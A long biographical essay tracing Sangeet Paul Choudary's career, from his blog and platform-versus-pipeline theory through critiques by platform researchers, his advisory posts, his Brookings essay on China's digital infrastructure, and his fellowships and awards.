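# Sangeet Paul Choudary: a professional biography, from platform strategy to the economics of AI

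## How did Choudary come to study platforms?

Sangeet Paul Choudary is a business writer and adviser who lives in Singapore. From 2012 Choudary wrote about platform companies such as Airbnb, first in a blog and later in books, including *Platform Revolution*, written with the researchers Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne. Since the book *Reshuffle* came out in 2025, Choudary has focused mainly on artificial intelligence and how it shifts power among workers, firms and industries. Thinkers50, an organisation that ranks management thinkers, lists Choudary's current roles in its profile *Sangeet Paul Choudary* as founder of Platformation Labs and senior fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. Dartmouth's profile of the same title adds a second senior fellowship, in the digital economy.

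A platform is a business that lets outside producers and consumers connect and trade with each other, and earns money from their exchanges. A credit card company, for example, links people who want to pay by card with shops that accept its cards, and collects a fee on each payment. Each shop that signs up makes the card more valuable to cardholders, and each new cardholder gives other shops more reason to sign up. This is called a network effect, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects also make platforms hard to start, because at first neither side has a reason to join.

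The credit card example comes from *Strategies for Two-Sided Markets* (2006), an article by Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne that predates Choudary's work by several years. They told managers that companies in banking, software and media make money by linking different groups of customers, and that this calls for its own kind of strategy. Newspapers, for instance, link readers to advertisers, and American health plans link patients to providers of care. Economists already called such arrangements "two-sided markets". Choudary has said that few people understood the platform model around 2010. That is probably fair for managers and founders, but much less so for the academics who studied it. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne all appear again in Choudary's story.

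### Education and first jobs

Most of this account up to 2012 relies on what Choudary said in two interviews with the alumni association of the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Bangalore: IIMBAA's *Student's Corner*, from 2020, and IIMBAA's *Trailblazers*. Both are friendly conversations about events long past, and neither interviewer pressed him for employers, titles or dates. The interviews agree on the main points, which lends the account some support, but both depend on his memory.

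Choudary graduated in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur in 2004. According to *Student's Corner*, Choudary had secured one of the best-paid jobs offered to that year's students but gave it up for a management degree. Choudary told the publication that going from an IIT to an Indian Institute of Management (IIM) was one of the most obvious career paths in India at the time. Choudary had calls from all the IIMs and chose Bangalore out of personal preference. A second source, IIM Bangalore's own page on Choudary, gives the years 2004 to 2006 for the PGP, the institute's two-year equivalent of an MBA.

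People at the institute did not talk much about internet business. Most students wanted jobs in finance, and marketing was the other usual choice, while Choudary hoped to work in consulting and was keen on the media industry. Choudary liked the strategy courses best and recalls two student projects with pleasure. One was about the Indian music industry. For the other, part of a Hewlett-Packard experimental laboratory, Choudary visited a village in Karnataka to see how technology had changed villagers' lives. The village project seems close to Choudary's later work, which has always been more about what a technology changes around it than about how it works.

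Choudary had several offers for his first job after the degree but chose, in the interview's words, "the wrong job". He began looking for another as soon as the course ended, which he calls the worst time to look because employers had already hired their new MBAs. He doesn't name the first employer or say what kind of work it was.

Choudary next worked at Yahoo, the web portal, and Intuit, the American maker of accounting and tax software. Neither interview includes a job title or starting date for either company. Choudary told *Trailblazers* that the two firms worked on the internet but "didn't quite fully grasp it". Out of that frustration, Choudary began to ask why digital businesses behaved so differently from others. In a much later episode of the podcast The Brand Called You, Choudary also discussed Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace company, as one of the businesses watched from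 outside during these years. Choudary concluded from the period that technology was not only moving offline business online but also changing how people organised economic and social life.

Intuit had at least one business in India of the kind Choudary later wrote about. Fasal, a service from its Intuit Labs arm, gave farmers market prices and weather advice and matched them with buyers, either agents at the wholesale markets or large companies. In Techsangam's *Intuit Fasal quietly disrupting the farm market intelligence space* (2012), a member of the Fasal team describes matching buyers and sellers as one of the service's main offerings. Choudary doesn't mention Fasal in either alumni interview, so the example shows only what the company was doing.

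### Evenings, weekends and 250 companies

Choudary gives slightly different starting points for the research. In one interview, Choudary dates an interest in how technology was changing the world to about 2007 or 2008. Two years after the degree, Choudary wanted to find a separate path, and it took another three years to work out what that path was. In the other interview, the work itself starts in 2010. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier date marks a general curiosity and the later one marks when Choudary began to act on it.

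Choudary did his research on evenings and weekends. He met people to learn how they pictured the internet and what they thought made it work. He also wrote to strangers around the world whose articles he had enjoyed, asked for a call to try out ideas, and was surprised by how many agreed. He built a data set of more than 250 companies, gathering whatever information he could find on each and working out how its business model operated. Sometime in 2011, he began to combine what he had learned into a single theory contrasting platforms with traditional "pipeline" businesses, which his later books set out.

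The data set is the most interesting part of this account and the hardest to assess. In neither interview does Choudary explain how the companies were chosen, what was recorded about each one, or how many had failed. The number of failures matters because someone who studies only successes such as Airbnb and Facebook will find features they share, but won't learn whether failed startups had the same features. In a 2014 interview with TechNode, a news site that covers technology in China, Choudary said that most businesses of this type fail because they never attract enough users to get going, lose control of noise and bad behaviour as they grow, or make money in ways that reduce the value for users. This suggests that he had looked at failed companies too. Still, the safest description of the 250 companies is a large private collection of cases in which an observant outsider found patterns,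 rather than a study that anyone else could check.

By early 2012, Choudary found his weekend work more absorbing than his weekday job. He resigned that summer and, according to the interview, was "without a clue" about what to do with the material. He had no book contract or university post, and there is no mention of a client in either interview.

### A blog and its first readers

Choudary's first product was a blog called Platform Thinking, written from a bedroom. Its early readers were people building startups. The blog's description of itself appears with posts reprinted next to Choudary's *Announcing Platform Scale, the book*. It offers help in turning an idea for a young venture into a business with less risk in the execution, and does not use the word "platform". An early author's note at The Next Web, a technology news site, is closer to Choudary's eventual subject. It describes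 Choudary as analysing business models for network businesses, with a book on the way that was also called *Platform Thinking*. The book Choudary had out by September 2015 was titled *Platform Scale*.

Recognition came quickly, and later biographies have inflated it. In 2014 TechNode introduced Choudary as the writer of a blog that Harvard Business School's centre for entrepreneurship had "ranked among the top startup blogs" for 2012 and 2013. This seems to refer to a reading list. Thomas Eisenmann, the Harvard Business School professor who was first author of the 2006 article on two-sided markets, compiled good posts on running startups at the end of each year, mainly for students. Eisenmann published the fourth list, *Managing Startups: Best Posts of 2012*, in December 2012. A copy at New Artist Model, a site for musicians, has more than a hundred entries, which are grouped by topic and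 not ranked. One entry, under business models, recommends Choudary's writing on platforms and network effects alongside work by the investor Brian Balfour. For 2013 Eisenmann picked two more of Choudary's posts, one about marketplaces for professional services and one about startups that grow by attaching themselves to a bigger platform, as Airbnb and PayPal did.

So a Harvard professor who knew the field very well thought the posts worth students' time two years in a row. That is a real distinction for a blog that was a few months old when first listed, though it was one professor's choice of posts and involved no ranking of blogs.

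The list also had readers outside the classroom. Fred Wilson, the New York venture capitalist, came across the 2012 edition in January 2013 and recommended it at once. In AVC's *MBA Everydays* (2013), he called it a revelation and saw it as a sign that education was changing, because practitioners were now writing the material that business schools taught from. For a short time, blog posts by founders and investors nearly served as the textbook, which helps to explain how someone with no academic post could find an audience in a subject that professors already taught.

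In May 2013, O'Reilly published *Managing Startups*, a collection of 72 posts from Eisenmann's latest selection. Its eleventh chapter, "Reverse Network Effects", matches the post by Choudary that Eisenmann had singled out in the list, and TechNode names Choudary as a contributor. A network effect makes a service better for each user as more people join, but Choudary argued in the post that past some point growth can make it worse. He saw this as perhaps the greatest danger facing the social networks of the day. The TechNode interview suggests that this happens when a community grows faster than its means of sorting good contributions from bad, and the noise makes the service worse for existing users.

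Choudary's recollection of this period is slightly inaccurate. According to *Trailblazers*, the blog had featured in "a book by Harvard Business School" by the end of 2012. The list appeared that December, but the book came out five months later, from O'Reilly rather than Harvard. Choudary also recalls a brief appearance on a recommended reading list from the Wall Street Journal's digital arm, but is the only source for this.

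The approach that mattered most for Choudary's career came at around the same time. Two of the world's leading researchers on platforms, whom he describes as "from MIT", got in touch and proposed working together. The interview does not name them, but they are almost certainly Parker and Van Alstyne, who had written the 2006 article with Eisenmann and later co-wrote *Platform Revolution* with Choudary. Both had research ties to MIT while holding professorships elsewhere, Parker at Tulane University and Van Alstyne at Boston University. *Student's Corner* describes the same event as a "partnership with MIT", which makes it sound like an agreement with the institution. The interview's version, with two interested researchers, is more modest and easier to believe. Choudary does not say how they found the blog. Eisenmann's list is an obvious possibility, since he had worked with both of them,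 but that is a guess.

In July 2015 Choudary spoke at a platform summit held by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy and advised the audience on how to design a platform around the interactions between its users. The initiative's report of the talk, *Sangeet Choudary* (2015), describes Choudary as an author and the founder of "Platform Lab".

### One firm, two names

That label is an early example of the confusion about the firm in nearly every biography of Choudary. The firm has been called both Platform Thinking Labs and Platformation Labs, and the available sources do not show when it began or when the name changed.

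Choudary founded his company sometime between 2012 and 2015. He told *Student's Corner* that he quit in 2012 and started "what I do now", which could equally mean the company or his research and blog. TechNode's long introduction from 2014 lists mentoring roles at three startup programmes and a dozen or so publications, but no company. It probably would have included the company if it was already trading under its own name. MIT's "Platform Lab" of September 2015 looks like a garbled form of Platform Thinking Labs, the name in the notes for a podcast on Fountain recorded after *Platform Scale* came out.

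The date of the name change is just as unclear. INSEAD Knowledge's *Sangeet Paul Choudary*, an undated biography from the business school's magazine, uses the name Platformation Labs. The latest honour it lists is from 2016–17, so the new name was probably in use by about then. MyData's *Sangeet Paul Choudary*, a conference page from 2020, gives the full legal name as Platformation Labs Pte. Ltd., the form used by private companies in Singapore. That same year, the alumni association's interviewer still asked about Platform Thinking Labs, and Choudary answered without correcting the name. The firm's own website is also headed Platform Thinking Labs. Most likely, there was a single business whose older name survived as a brand. Singapore's company register would be the place to look for a firm date.

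In 2020, Choudary described the firm as a think tank that researches how technology changes business and licenses the results to other companies. He said he also personally advised chief executives. The firm's website offers reports on the platform economy, all by Choudary, and advisory projects that last several weeks. The firm therefore sells the kind of research he had published for free on his blog.

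## What did Choudary's platform work argue?

Choudary built the theory on a contrast between platforms and the way most firms have always worked, which is to make a product or service and sell it to customers. He first called such a business a "pipe" and later a "pipeline", because value flows through it in one direction, from maker to buyer. On a platform, outsiders do much of the producing.

Choudary took the contrast to a general audience in a 2013 opinion piece for Wired and expanded on it soon afterwards for TechNode. He called a television channel a pipe and YouTube a platform, and drew the same distinction between Encyclopaedia Britannica and Wikipedia, and between the classroom and Udemy, an online marketplace for courses. Wikipedia is an odd choice because a charity runs it and takes no cut. Choudary was evidently sorting businesses more by who produces the content than by how the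 owner makes money.

He also told TechNode that he expected platforms to emerge next in industries with inefficient gatekeepers, a few firms with privileged access to supply (as hotels once had with spare rooms), or many small providers. He thought education, law and healthcare were ready, but that regulation would hold back change. He called the disruption "bound to happen" but gave no date, so the forecast can't really be tested.

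### *Platform Scale* and the core interaction

Choudary's *Platform Scale*, which his own firm published in September 2015, turned the blog's ideas into a manual for founders. Eleven chapters deal with the difficulty of starting a platform, known as the chicken-and-egg problem. One covers how PayPal and Reddit faked activity to get started, and another covers how to start in very small markets. The last part of the book discusses reverse network effects, the blog's argument that growth can eventually make a service worse.

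*The Platform Manifesto* (Choudary, 2015), a slide deck adapted from the book, defines platform scale as growth that comes from orchestrating an ecosystem. The ecosystem is the outside firms and people whose work a platform depends on and partly controls. Pipe scale, by contrast, is growth that comes from coordinating a firm's own labour and resources. A few of the deck's sixteen principles, such as "data is the new dollar", are little more than slogans, but the better ones point to something a manager would do differently. For instance, a pipeline's managers worry about idle supply and unmet demand, while a platform's managers have to worry about failed interactions, such as when a seller lists something and hears from no one, or a buyer finds nothing suitable. Choudary says Facebook avoided this early on by opening inside college campuses, where many users already knew each other.

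The main design idea is the core interaction, the one exchange between producers and consumers that a platform must get right before adding anything else. According to the Philippine news site Rappler's report of Choudary's advice, Uber's core interaction is a passenger getting a ride on demand from a driver who sets his own schedule.

Choudary explained the method at the MIT platform summit in July 2015, and TechTarget's *The platform business model* has the fullest report of the talk. Companies that go digital often begin with the technology, which is like building a factory and hoping a product comes out. Choudary advised them to design the interaction first and let it determine the infrastructure.

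Each interaction contains three exchanges. People trade information and decide on the strength of it whether to deal with each other. Goods or a service then change hands, and some form of currency goes back to the producer. Airbnb makes a convenient illustration:

- A host has to describe a room well enough for a stranger to choose it, so the site needs listings, photographs and search.
- The guest has to get the room the host described, so the site needs ratings and some way of screening hosts.
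- The host has to receive the money, so the site needs a payment system.

Each piece of technology deals with a step that might go wrong, and a feature that helps with none of these steps can be built later. The currency need not be money; someone who posts on Twitter, for example, gets attention in return.

The next aim is to make the interaction efficient and repeatable, much as a manufacturer does with a production process. People who find it easy take part more often, others join them, and a network effect sets in. Openness then leads to bad producers and more choice than anyone can search through. Choudary recommended controls on who may produce and filters on what consumers see. According to MIT IDE, he said in the same talk that Twitter had very few filters in 2015 and Airbnb had many.

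The method also changes what a company should measure. Choudary said that where the service varies from one provider to the next, the availability of providers matters as well as their number. A site with a thousand registered plumbers is no use to someone with a flooded kitchen if none is free that day.

This is probably the most useful part of Choudary's platform work, because it gives a founder a list of places to look when a platform isn't working. However, a founder can't use it to predict whether enough people will want the interaction.

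### Three changes in strategy

Choudary wrote the next two works with Parker and Van Alstyne, and his name comes last on both. Their book came out on 28 March 2016, according to MIT IDE's *Platform Revolution* (2016). In a passage reprinted in Thinkers' *Book Extract*, they wrote that a platform's owner is also responsible for setting rules for the exchanges. Harvard Business Review published their article "Pipelines, Platforms, and the New Rules of Strategy" in April.

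"Pipelines, Platforms, and the New Rules of Strategy" was for executives who had learned strategy from the five-forces model, Michael Porter's way of judging an industry by the power of its suppliers, buyers, rivals, possible entrants and substitutes. In the abstract, available in Oxford University Press' *Research Insights 5.3*, the three authors objected that this model describes competition among pipelines, companies that own or control most of what they need. A platform's critical asset is its community of members, which lies outside the company.

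Read together with the summary Choudary later gave IIMBAA, the theory describes three changes in a company that becomes a platform. The company stops trying to control resources and instead orchestrates resources that belong to other people. Its main job shifts from production to enabling exchanges. And it grows through demand-side economies of scale, whereas a pipeline relies on supply-side economies of scale.

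A steelworks can make each tonne more cheaply as it grows because it spreads the cost of its furnaces over more steel. This is supply-side scale. Demand-side scale is another name for the network effect. In a slide talk, Parker and Van Alstyne (2015) used Carnegie Steel and the Ford Model T as examples of supply-side scale, and Windows and social networks as examples of demand-side scale.

### What it costs to add a room

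Choudary's usual example is hotels against Airbnb. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the argument works.

Suppose a hotel company wants to build 100 more rooms at $200,000 each. It needs $20 million before the first guest arrives. Each room brings in $150 a night for 200 nights a year, or $30,000, and costs $15,000 a year to staff and maintain. That leaves $15,000 a room each year, so the company takes more than 13 years to get its money back.

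Now suppose a platform adds 100 rooms in homes that other people have already paid for. It spends $200 to find and check each new host, or $20,000 in total. Each host lets a room for only 40 nights a year at $100 a night, and the platform takes 15%, or $600 a year. That is a small fraction of what the hotel makes on a room, but it repays the $200 in four months.

So the platform can grow about as fast as it can sign up hosts, while the hotel company must first raise money and build. But most of the cost has shifted to the host, who bought the home, cleans the room and bears the loss when nobody books.

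So far the example shows only that the platform gets its supply cheaply. The network effect is a separate advantage. Adding a room to a hotel does very little for its existing guests, but adding a listing to a platform gives every traveller more choice. That attracts more travellers, whose bookings attract more hosts. Choudary tends to conflate the two advantages. In the IIMBAA interview he explained demand-side scale partly by saying that the ecosystem provides the resources, which is a point about who pays for the supply.

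### Old ideas and new ones

Little of the economics in Choudary's platform work originated with him. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole published an analysis of competition between platforms in 2003, and Parker and Van Alstyne published work on two-sided networks in 2005, seven years before Choudary left his job to write.

Choudary seems to have contributed the contrast between platforms and pipes, which he used in print before any joint publication, and the habit of starting from the interaction. In Ouishare's interview *On scaling & platforms*, he said that platform thinking was new because it moved attention from goods and services to the interaction they lead to. Economists had mostly studied how a platform should set prices for its two sides. Choudary asked what has to happen between two strangers for a deal to go through, which is a more useful question for a product designer. Still,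 it is hard to separate his contribution cleanly from that of his co-authors. The slides of *The Platform Manifesto* come from a book with only Choudary's name on it, but they carry a copyright notice for all three authors.

### Sales and reprints

The books seem to have sold well, but the claims come without sales figures. Choudary told IIMBAA that both were international bestsellers. The manifesto's slides call *Platform Scale* an "Amazon bestseller", a label a book can earn by briefly ranking high in one category. W. W. Norton's page for *Platform Revolution* quotes a review in The European Magazine, whose reviewer acknowledged that it was "not the first book on the subject" but credited its clarity and use of facts with making it a business bestseller for 2016.

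The article's recognition is better documented. Thinkers50 says Choudary's platform work has appeared four times in Harvard Business Review's "Must Reads" collections and was selected as one of the magazine's top ten ideas in strategy. Penguin India's *Platform Scale* (2021) ranks the article among the magazine's "top-ten strategy articles ever", next to work by Porter and Clayton Christensen. Each collection contains about ten articles, so that claim may well come from the article's inclusion in a volume on strategy. Four reprints are still a good sign that the magazine's editors thought the article would stay relevant.

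### Do platforms win?

In the abstract of their 2016 article, Choudary and his co-authors made the boldest claim in his platform work: when a platform enters the market of a pure pipeline business, it "nearly always wins". They cited the iPhone, which was launched in 2007 and by 2015 took 92% of global profits in mobile phones. The example is weaker than it looks, because some of those profits come from Apple designing its phones and selling them at a high margin, as a very good pipeline business would. Cusumano, Yoffie and Gawer (2020), in *The Future of Platforms*, also treat Nokia and BlackBerry as early platform successes that later faded. If they are right, the iPhone beat other platforms as well as pipelines.

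Criticism from these three researchers is hard to dismiss because they agree that platforms matter. Gawer and Cusumano had published a book on the subject by 2002. They later compared the 43 largest listed platform companies of 1995 to 2015 with 100 conventional firms in the same businesses.

| Typical firm, 1995–2015 | Platforms | Conventional firms |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $4.3 billion | $4.8 billion |
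| Employees | 9,872 | 19,000 |
| Operating profit | 21% | 12% |
| Market value | $21.7 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Yearly sales growth | 18% | 9% |

The successful platforms did roughly as much business with half the staff, which partly supports Choudary. The figures imply that they were worth about five times as much per employee. Choudary told IIMBAA that platforms' value per employee was 20 to 200 times that of competitors, a range that presumably comes from striking individual cases.

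The researchers also found that 209 direct competitors of the 43 platforms had failed or disappeared as independent companies, and reported the results in a 2019 Harvard Business Review article on why most platforms fail. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2019), a former IBM executive who summarised the research, 174 of the 209 were transaction platforms, which help people trade goods, services or information. Most of Choudary's examples are of this type. The failed companies lasted 4.9 years on average, with a median of three.

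The researchers chose the 209 failures because they had competed with the 43 successes, and a market with a dominant company may have more failures than most, so the 83% share of failures in the sample is not a failure rate for platforms in general. Long-term success was also rare in a separate count by the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, which found that fewer than 15% of business ecosystems were sustainable in the long run.

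The claim about platforms and pipelines could still be true, since platforms could beat pipelines as a group even if most individual platforms lose to other platforms. eBay's Chinese business, for example, lost to Alibaba, whose payment system held the buyer's money until the buyer was satisfied. But an executive deciding whether to build a platform needs to know the odds against other platforms as well as the odds against pipelines.

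Choudary had acknowledged the risk in *Platform Scale*, where two of the six parts deal with platforms that can't get started or that get worse as they grow. He and the critics differ more over the causes. The causes he gave TechNode in 2014 were mostly design faults, such as poor control of noise. Cusumano and colleagues put more weight on money and competition, citing companies that charged one side of the platform the wrong price, paid too much to attract users, or entered the market too late.

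Their deeper objection is that a network effect does not guarantee a profit. Eastwood's 2019 article *Digital platforms*, based on an interview with Cusumano, contrasts Airbnb with Uber. Airbnb rents out homes that already exist and has few fixed costs, which Cusumano called "almost like free money". Uber owns no taxis either, and its drivers and riders attract each other, but it had to pay heavily to recruit and keep drivers while charging less than taxis. Choudary's summary does not separate the network effect from cheap supply, though Uber had the first without the second.

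Users can also weaken a network effect by using several platforms at once, as people do when they keep both Uber and Lyft on their phones. Neither company can then count on keeping the customers that its size attracts. Cusumano was too pessimistic in seeing little chance of Uber making a profit in the foreseeable future. Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023, though only after years of very large losses.

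### The pandemic edition

Penguin India published the revised edition, *Platform Scale: For a Post-Pandemic World*, in January 2021. The book is still a guide to building platforms, but *Platform economy in a post-pandemic world*, an excerpt, is mostly about who gains power over whom.

One of his examples is the cinema. Before the pandemic, cinemas had about three months to show a new film before anyone could rent or stream it. With cinemas shut, Universal released *Trolls World Tour* to home viewers, and the cinema chain AMC retaliated by barring the studio's films. Amazon bought the rights to show new Bollywood films directly on its streaming service. Choudary expected a lasting shift in bargaining power towards Amazon and Netflix, because they had gathered the audience in one place. He expected large online grocers to gain bargaining power too, as they could use what they knew about demand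 to manage their stock and suppliers.

Netflix, however, is closer to a pipeline by Choudary's own definition, since it chooses and pays for its films and sends them to subscribers. He conceded that it may not use an open ecosystem of producers, but argued that it benefits from many of the same drivers. This concession is larger than he made it sound, because if the power comes from having gathered the customers, a big enough pipeline can have it too, and the line between pipelines and platforms matters less than the earlier books suggest.

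Choudary had also become more critical of platforms. In 2015 he advised designers to learn from games, which he called addictive because they give players a sense of progress, and in his manifesto he praised habits as a way to keep users without locking them in. In the later IIMBAA interview he named recommendation engines and other "behavior design mechanisms" among the ways dominant platforms exploit the people who depend on them. He blamed competition rather than a lack of ethics. He argued that any firm will try to monopolise whatever is scarce and make everyone else in the chain interchangeable, and that the scarce thing was now data and the ability to act on it.

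## Whom has Choudary advised, and what do the posts and honours show?

Platformation Labs earns its money from research licences and from Choudary's advice to chief executives. It can license an existing study to several companies, while advice takes up Choudary's own time. The author's note to his 2020 essay for the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, describes the business as "a C-level advisory firm", meaning that it advises the most senior executives. That is probably more accurate than Choudary's own term, "think tank", which usually suggests a staff of researchers rather than a single author.

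Speaking also seems to be a large part of his business. Choudary told IIMBAA in 2020 that he had spoken at more than 300 global summits, which averages about three a month since 2012. The speakers' agency AAE Speakers has listed his fee for global events as $50,000 to $100,000, though speakers often charge less or nothing at policy conferences.

A few of the engagements sound grander than they were. Several biographies say Choudary spoke at the G20 summit. INSEAD Knowledge uses the more careful phrase "G20 Summit 2014 events", which seems to refer to the Global Café, a series of talks Brisbane hosted around the leaders' meeting.

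### Forty companies, mostly unnamed

Choudary told IIMBAA that he worked with "over 32" Fortune 500 companies. The World Economic Forum's profile gives the number as more than 35. Thinkers50 (2021), the September announcement of that year's strategy shortlist, gives more than 40, as does a Dartmouth profile that mentions an award from late 2025. The count rose by a quarter in about a year and did not change for the next four years.

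This is Choudary's own figure, which other organisations have repeated, and it comes without a list of companies. It is also unclear what counts as advice, since the wording would fit both a half-day workshop for directors and a year's work on a new business. The companies whose boards he is said to have advised don't help much either, because the Fortune 500 ranks American companies, while ING is Dutch, Standard Bank South African, Grupo Pão de Açúcar Brazilian and Firstsource Indian.

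Choudary's post at Firstsource, an outsourcing company, is the most clearly confirmed, because the company itself lists Choudary as the advisory board member for strategy. Dartmouth's profile also lists past service on the advisory boards of ING, Standard Bank and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. Standard Bank worked with Choudary on a paper about platform businesses in Africa, so the two had at least a working relationship. This is a guess, but the Singapore entry may refer to the ASEAN Financial Innovation Network, a body backed by the World Bank and Singapore's government, whose board Choudary joined in 2020.

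Choudary's role at Grupo Pão de Açúcar, a food retailer, is less clear. Thinkers50 listed the company among his advisory boards and ministerial committees in 2021, but other biographies describe him as a member of its board of directors. Directors, unlike advisers, vote on company decisions and are legally responsible for them. The company's annual reports name its directors, so they would show whether he was one.

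### Advice in India and Denmark

Choudary also sat on an advisory committee at India's Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs. Thinkers50 listed the appointment as current in 2021, and Dartmouth now lists it as a former post. The committee reportedly had four members and advised on digital public goods, meaning software and data standards that any city can use without paying a private supplier. The subject fits his work on what happens when one company owns the system everyone else depends on. It is not known what Choudary recommended or whether the ministry acted on it.

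Biographies credit Choudary's advice with helping to bring about two agreements in Denmark in 2018: a deal for Airbnb to share data with the government, and what they describe as the world's first collective agreement between a platform company and a trade union.

The programme for the Danish Confederation of Trade Unions' *Nordic Conference on The Platform Economy* (2017) lists Choudary as the first speaker in the opening session, on how regulation could create a level playing field. He shared the 75-minute session with an official of the European Trade Union Confederation and an economist from the International Labour Organization, for which he later wrote a paper on labour platforms. He reportedly addressed the Danish parliament the year after the conference.

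The talk may also plausibly have influenced the policy. According to WageIndicator's *Denmark* (2018), the government and three other parties reached an agreement on platform work that summer, after a trade union confederation proposed closer control of the platforms. If this was the confederation that invited Choudary, his ideas could have reached ministers through its proposal. But WageIndicator does not mention him, and many other people were advising the unions at the time. The 2017 conference alone had more than a dozen other speakers, including labour lawyers and union organisers.

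The Airbnb deal was mainly a tax measure, though biographies describe it as open data regulation. Airbnb agreed to report hosts' earnings to the tax authority, and data that only the authority sees is not open. The collective agreement covered domestic workers who found jobs through the platform Hilfr. It was the first of its kind, but Social Europe's *Collective-bargaining rights for platform workers* argues that a later ruling by Denmark's competition authority undermined it.

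The influence of Choudary's advice on either event is unconfirmed without a Danish official or public document that credits it. The evidence supports only the claim that Danish unions wanted to hear from him while they were working out their position.

### China as a platform

Choudary's best-known policy work is *China's country-as-platform strategy for global influence*, an essay Brookings published in November 2020. He had argued in the Straits Times in 2018 that Singapore should think like a platform. The Brookings essay applied that idea to China and to the question of who gains power over whom.

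Its central idea is what Choudary calls a control point, a part of a system that others have to go through. Anyone can read and use the code of Android, Google's phone software, but a developer who wants to reach most Android users has to pass Google's app store review, so Google still sets the rules. Choudary argued that China was trying to gain the same kind of control in other countries by exporting digital infrastructure and helping to write technical standards. He found this in four areas.

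- **Trade.** Alibaba built hubs that give small businesses abroad logistics, payments and quicker customs clearance, and connected them to hubs in China. Malaysia joined in 2017, followed by Belgium, Rwanda and Ethiopia.
- **Payments.** Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, supplied banks and digital wallets abroad with shared technology.
- **Cities.** Huawei had systems for managing traffic and services in more than 200 cities, and Chinese firms were prominent in setting standards for 5G networks.
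- **Identity.** ZTE helped Venezuela to build a national card that combines payments with data on what citizens do.

The section on payments shows most clearly how control could build up. Banks normally need agreements to move money between their systems, and more agreements to move it across a border. If they all run Ant's software, they are in effect already on one system, and Ant can settle the cross-border payments itself. Alibaba and Ant also bought stakes in payment companies in Pakistan, Thailand, the Philippines and India, typically on condition that those companies moved to Alibaba's cloud. Because Ant supplied the technology and left the lending to local banks, it could expand without banking licences. Choudary thought this would let Ant set payment standards. He also argued that a move away from the dollar would weaken American control over Chinese transactions.

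This explains well how a supplier becomes hard to replace, but it is less convincing as an account of a platform. The trade hubs fit Choudary's definition well, because each new country gives businesses in the others more people to trade with. But a city that buys a traffic system from Huawei is mostly a customer buying a product, which is how a pipeline works. Choudary would probably answer that data from many cities improves the software for all of them. That may be true, but any software company with many customers can have the same advantage.

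The essay also treats the Chinese state and Chinese companies as close partners in one strategy, although regulators had stopped Ant's stock market listing that same month. Choudary took the halt as proof of the state's power over its platforms, but it also shows that Beijing was willing to hurt the company that mattered most to the payments plan. He also overstated how developed China's social credit system was, describing a national system of scores that determine citizens' rights. In 2020 it was still mostly a patchwork of local trials and blacklists.

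Brookings published the essay as commentary and states that each publication represents only its author's views. Choudary wrote that understanding the strategy would be key to the incoming Biden administration's relations with China, but there is no sign that the administration used the essay. Writing the essay does not amount to a post at Brookings, though one biography calls Choudary a former technology policy researcher there. The author's note mentions only Platformation Labs and *Platform Revolution*.

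### Fellowships and visiting roles

Choudary has never been a professor at any of the institutions that usually appear in his biographies.

| Institution | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Senior fellow | Current |
| Dartmouth, Irving Institute for Energy and Society | Senior fellow, digital economy | Current |
| INSEAD | Entrepreneur-in-residence | Past |
| MIT Platform Strategy Summit | Co-chair | Past |
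| Center for Global Enterprise | Research fellow | Past |

A university normally hires a professor through an academic search, to teach and publish peer-reviewed research. A research centre can appoint a fellow much more freely, often part-time, and the fellow usually keeps another job. The Berkeley fellowship is with a technology leadership programme at the Haas business school. The Dartmouth fellowship is at an energy institute, where Choudary works on how digital systems might coordinate energy supply and use.

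An entrepreneur-in-residence is a businessperson who advises a school's students and founders. INSEAD Knowledge still describes the role in the present tense, but Thinkers50 lists it as a previous one. The MIT summit is a conference, so co-chairing it is not a job at the university. The Center for Global Enterprise is a New York think tank, not a university.

Readers can easily mistake Choudary for a professor because Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The Most Influential Business School Professors Of 2025* lists him with "UC Berkeley (Haas)" after his name. The same list of award winners includes people from ordinary companies, so being on it doesn't quite amount to being called a professor. His posts do show that several universities valued having him, and his two current posts are in quite different fields.

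### How the honours work

Choudary received his first major recognition from Thinkers50 in 2016, when it named him to its Radar. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, the Radar is an annual list of 30 emerging management thinkers that began that year, so Choudary was in the first group. The list is separate from Thinkers50's main ranking of 50 thinkers, a difference that INSEAD Knowledge blurs by calling the Radar "a global ranking of management thinkers".

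The World Economic Forum made Choudary a Young Global Leader in 2017. Each year the Forum picks around a hundred nominees under 40 for a programme that lasts several years. The title therefore reflects promise and connections as well as past work. Choudary also formerly led a working group on the Forum's council on platforms.

In 2020 IIM Bangalore gave Choudary its Distinguished Alumnus Award, fourteen years after he finished his degree there. According to the Forum's profile, he was the award's youngest recipient. Only the institute's graduates are eligible, and neither the Forum nor IIMBAA explains how winners are chosen.

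Choudary won the Thinkers50 Strategy Award in 2025, as Thinkers50 (2025) announced after a ceremony in London on 4 November. The other entries that year included Richard Rumelt, a leading scholar of strategy, and the marketing writer Seth Godin. Thinkers50's own profile of Choudary also lists the award for 2021, but he was only shortlisted that year. Thinkers50's *Distinguished Achievement Awards*, the official record for 2021, names Katy Milkman of the Wharton School as the recipient and includes Choudary on a shortlist of eight entries.

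In 2025, Thinkers50 charged a non-refundable £50 for each nomination. It says it receives "thousands" of nominations, so the fees probably total at least £100,000 in an award year. It says the fees cover part of the cost of assessing entries. Under its rules, people may nominate themselves, and there is no public vote. Staff judge the nominations and may consult advisers, whose names they can keep confidential. They can also honour someone nobody nominated.

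The fee is too small to matter much, and paying it does not buy a place on the shortlist. The private judging is a bigger limitation, since outsiders can't see how close the decision was or why Choudary won. The criteria reward visibility as well as the quality of the ideas, so a thinker who is already well known has an advantage, and the award then makes that thinker better known. The award is good evidence of Choudary's standing among people who follow management ideas, but it doesn't test whether the ideas are right.

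Accounts also differ on what the 2025 award was for. Dartmouth says Choudary won for his work on platforms, while Firstsource calls *Reshuffle*, his 2025 book on AI, "Thinkers50 award-winning". Thinkers50's list of 2025 recipients supports Dartmouth's account, since it describes Choudary as "The Platform Thinker" and names no book. The award's criteria also refer to a thinker rather than a publication.

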